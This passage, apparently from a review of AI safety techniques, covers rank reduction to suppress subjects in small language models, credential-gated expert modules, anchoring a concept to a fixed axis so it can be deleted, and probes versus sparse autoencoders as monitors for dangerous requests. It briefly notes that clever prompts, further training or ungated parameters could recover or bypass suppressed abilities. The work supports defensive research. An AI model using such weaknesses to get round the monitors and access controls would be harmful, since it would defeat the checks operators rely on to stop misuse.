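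When checking whether brackets balance, Pythia-1B still solved easy examples at moderate ranks but lost accuracy on hard ones. An operator could therefore start each request at a low privilege level and raise it only if the model is uncertain. This used less privilege on average than a fixed level with the same accuracy, but sometimes required several runs.

A single difficulty setting wouldn't separate chemistry from history, so the researchers reduced the rank of individual blocks in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Most cuts had little effect, but a few damaged performance on particular subjects. The researchers then searched for combinations of cuts and found some that suppressed chemistry, or chemistry and biology together, while preserving accuracy on other subjects.

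This approach has no reconstruction error for the operator to add back. But the pieces of a matrix have no labels, so the operator has to find out by experiment which subjects a cut affects. School subjects are also much broader than a dangerous concept such as nerve agents, and half a billion parameters is small for a language model. Rauba and colleagues found that probes could recover much less information at low rank, which suggests that the cuts removed ability rather than just causing refusals. But they warn that clever prompts or further training might recover suppressed abilities.

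### Modules that require authorisation

None of these methods can distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone building a weapon if both send the same text. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes checking who the user is as well as what the model is about to write.

The proposal adds a small expert module for each risky subject, with a gate that switches it on. During training, only examples of advanced virology would update the virology module, and they would also train its gate to open. This technique, called gradient routing, is meant to store specialist knowledge in the module, so that the model has to open the gate to use it.

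Suppose a user asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The model starts to answer and opens the virology gate. The software detects this and checks the user's credentials, such as confirmed employment at a research institution. If the user has none, the software stops the answer.

Wybitul argues that gated modules have an advantage over probes and SAEs, which can't guarantee that the model uses the concepts they identify. A gate would be part of the model's computation, and the model would have an incentive to open it because the module helps with the answer.

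The proposal is untested. Ordinary parts of the model might learn virology from unlabelled text, and the model could then answer virology questions without opening the gate. Developers would also have to choose the risky subjects during the original training. The credential check doesn't depend on gates, though. Wybitul suggests companies could start with classifiers that read the model's output, and a probe or an SAE feature could trigger the same check.

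### Giving a concept a fixed place

Developers could also decide before training where a model will represent a dangerous concept. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) tested this in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, using small networks that compress colours into four or five numbers and then reconstruct the colours.

They chose the first axis for red. The network scales each compressed colour z to length 1, and a penalty keeps different colours from crowding together. For the few examples with a "red" label, training adds another penalty:

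anchor penalty = 1 − z · v

where v is the chosen axis. The penalty is zero when z points exactly along v. About 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 were enough to put red in the right place.

The operator can then suppress red while the network runs by setting the first number to zero, which changes (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) to (0, 0.6, 0, 0), or delete red permanently by zeroing the weights that write to and read from that axis. The table shows how much each method increased the mean squared error on different colours.

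| Colour | Suppression | Deletion | Deletion after reserving the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey and white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Outputting middle grey instead of red would give an error of 0.25, and outputting a random colour would give 0.33 on average. Both methods therefore removed red almost completely.

The first attempt to delete red also destroyed cyan, its opposite, which had come to rely on the same axis. To prevent this, Fraser and Wielopolski trained new networks with a penalty that pushed every colour away from the red axis, strongly at first and then more weakly, while the labelled examples pulled red towards it. In their ICLR 2026 poster, they measured precision by how much of the variation in damage from deletion was explained by a colour's similarity to red. In the selected networks, this was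 37% for the first design and 98% for the second.

These results come from the most selective of the best networks among 60 training runs for each design, although all 60 runs put red roughly where the researchers wanted it. A language model would be a much harder test. It has far more concepts than dimensions, so it could reserve whole axes for only a few of them. The concept "help with nerve agents" also has a less clear boundary than red, and the knowledge it requires overlaps with ordinary chemistry.

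### When features are worth weaker performance

When a danger is known and good examples of it exist, a linear probe is usually the better monitor. It also takes much less computation. In Gemma 2 9B, a probe needs 3,584 multiplications per token, while the encoder of an SAE with 131,072 features needs about 470 million. An operator could run a thousand probes with less than 1% of the SAE's computation.

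The case for SAE features is stronger when good labels are hard to get. A language model could easily write AxBench's examples because they covered ordinary concepts. But detailed examples of weapons work are dangerous to collect, and nobody can collect examples of a failure that hasn't yet occurred. An SAE is trained without labels, although a team still needs some evidence to decide which features to block.

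Labels can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that fires on ungrammatical sentences and used it to check a well-known set of grammar judgements. The majority vote of three language models differed from the set's labels on 25% of sentences. On those sentences, the feature matched the majority vote much more often than a probe trained on the original labels did. The two were about equally accurate across all sentences, so the feature was most useful for finding mistakes in the data.

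A person can also read a list of features. A probe's score doesn't show why a prompt scored high, while several active features may point to separate reasons. But the labels can mislead here too. One feature separated Italian places from others with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Researchers can also learn about a probe by running it on ordinary text and reading the passages that score highest. Kantamneni and colleagues did this with a probe for AI-written text and found that it responded mostly to punctuation. The AI-written examples in its training data ended with a full stop more often than the human ones.

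Probes, gates and anchored concepts all require someone to name the concept first. Rank limits don't, but they give the operator nothing to interpret. Only an SAE provides a list of concepts that nobody chose in advance, though the list is incomplete. That can justify using an SAE despite its weaker detection when a team is auditing a model, cleaning training data or deciding which probes to build, because missing a concept at that stage doesn't by itself let a dangerous request through.

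The case for an SAE is less clear when an operator wants to flag anything unfamiliar. Like SAE features, scores on raw activations need no labels, and they have detected anomalies about as well. The main reason to use an SAE there is that the reviewer who receives an alert can see which features caused it.
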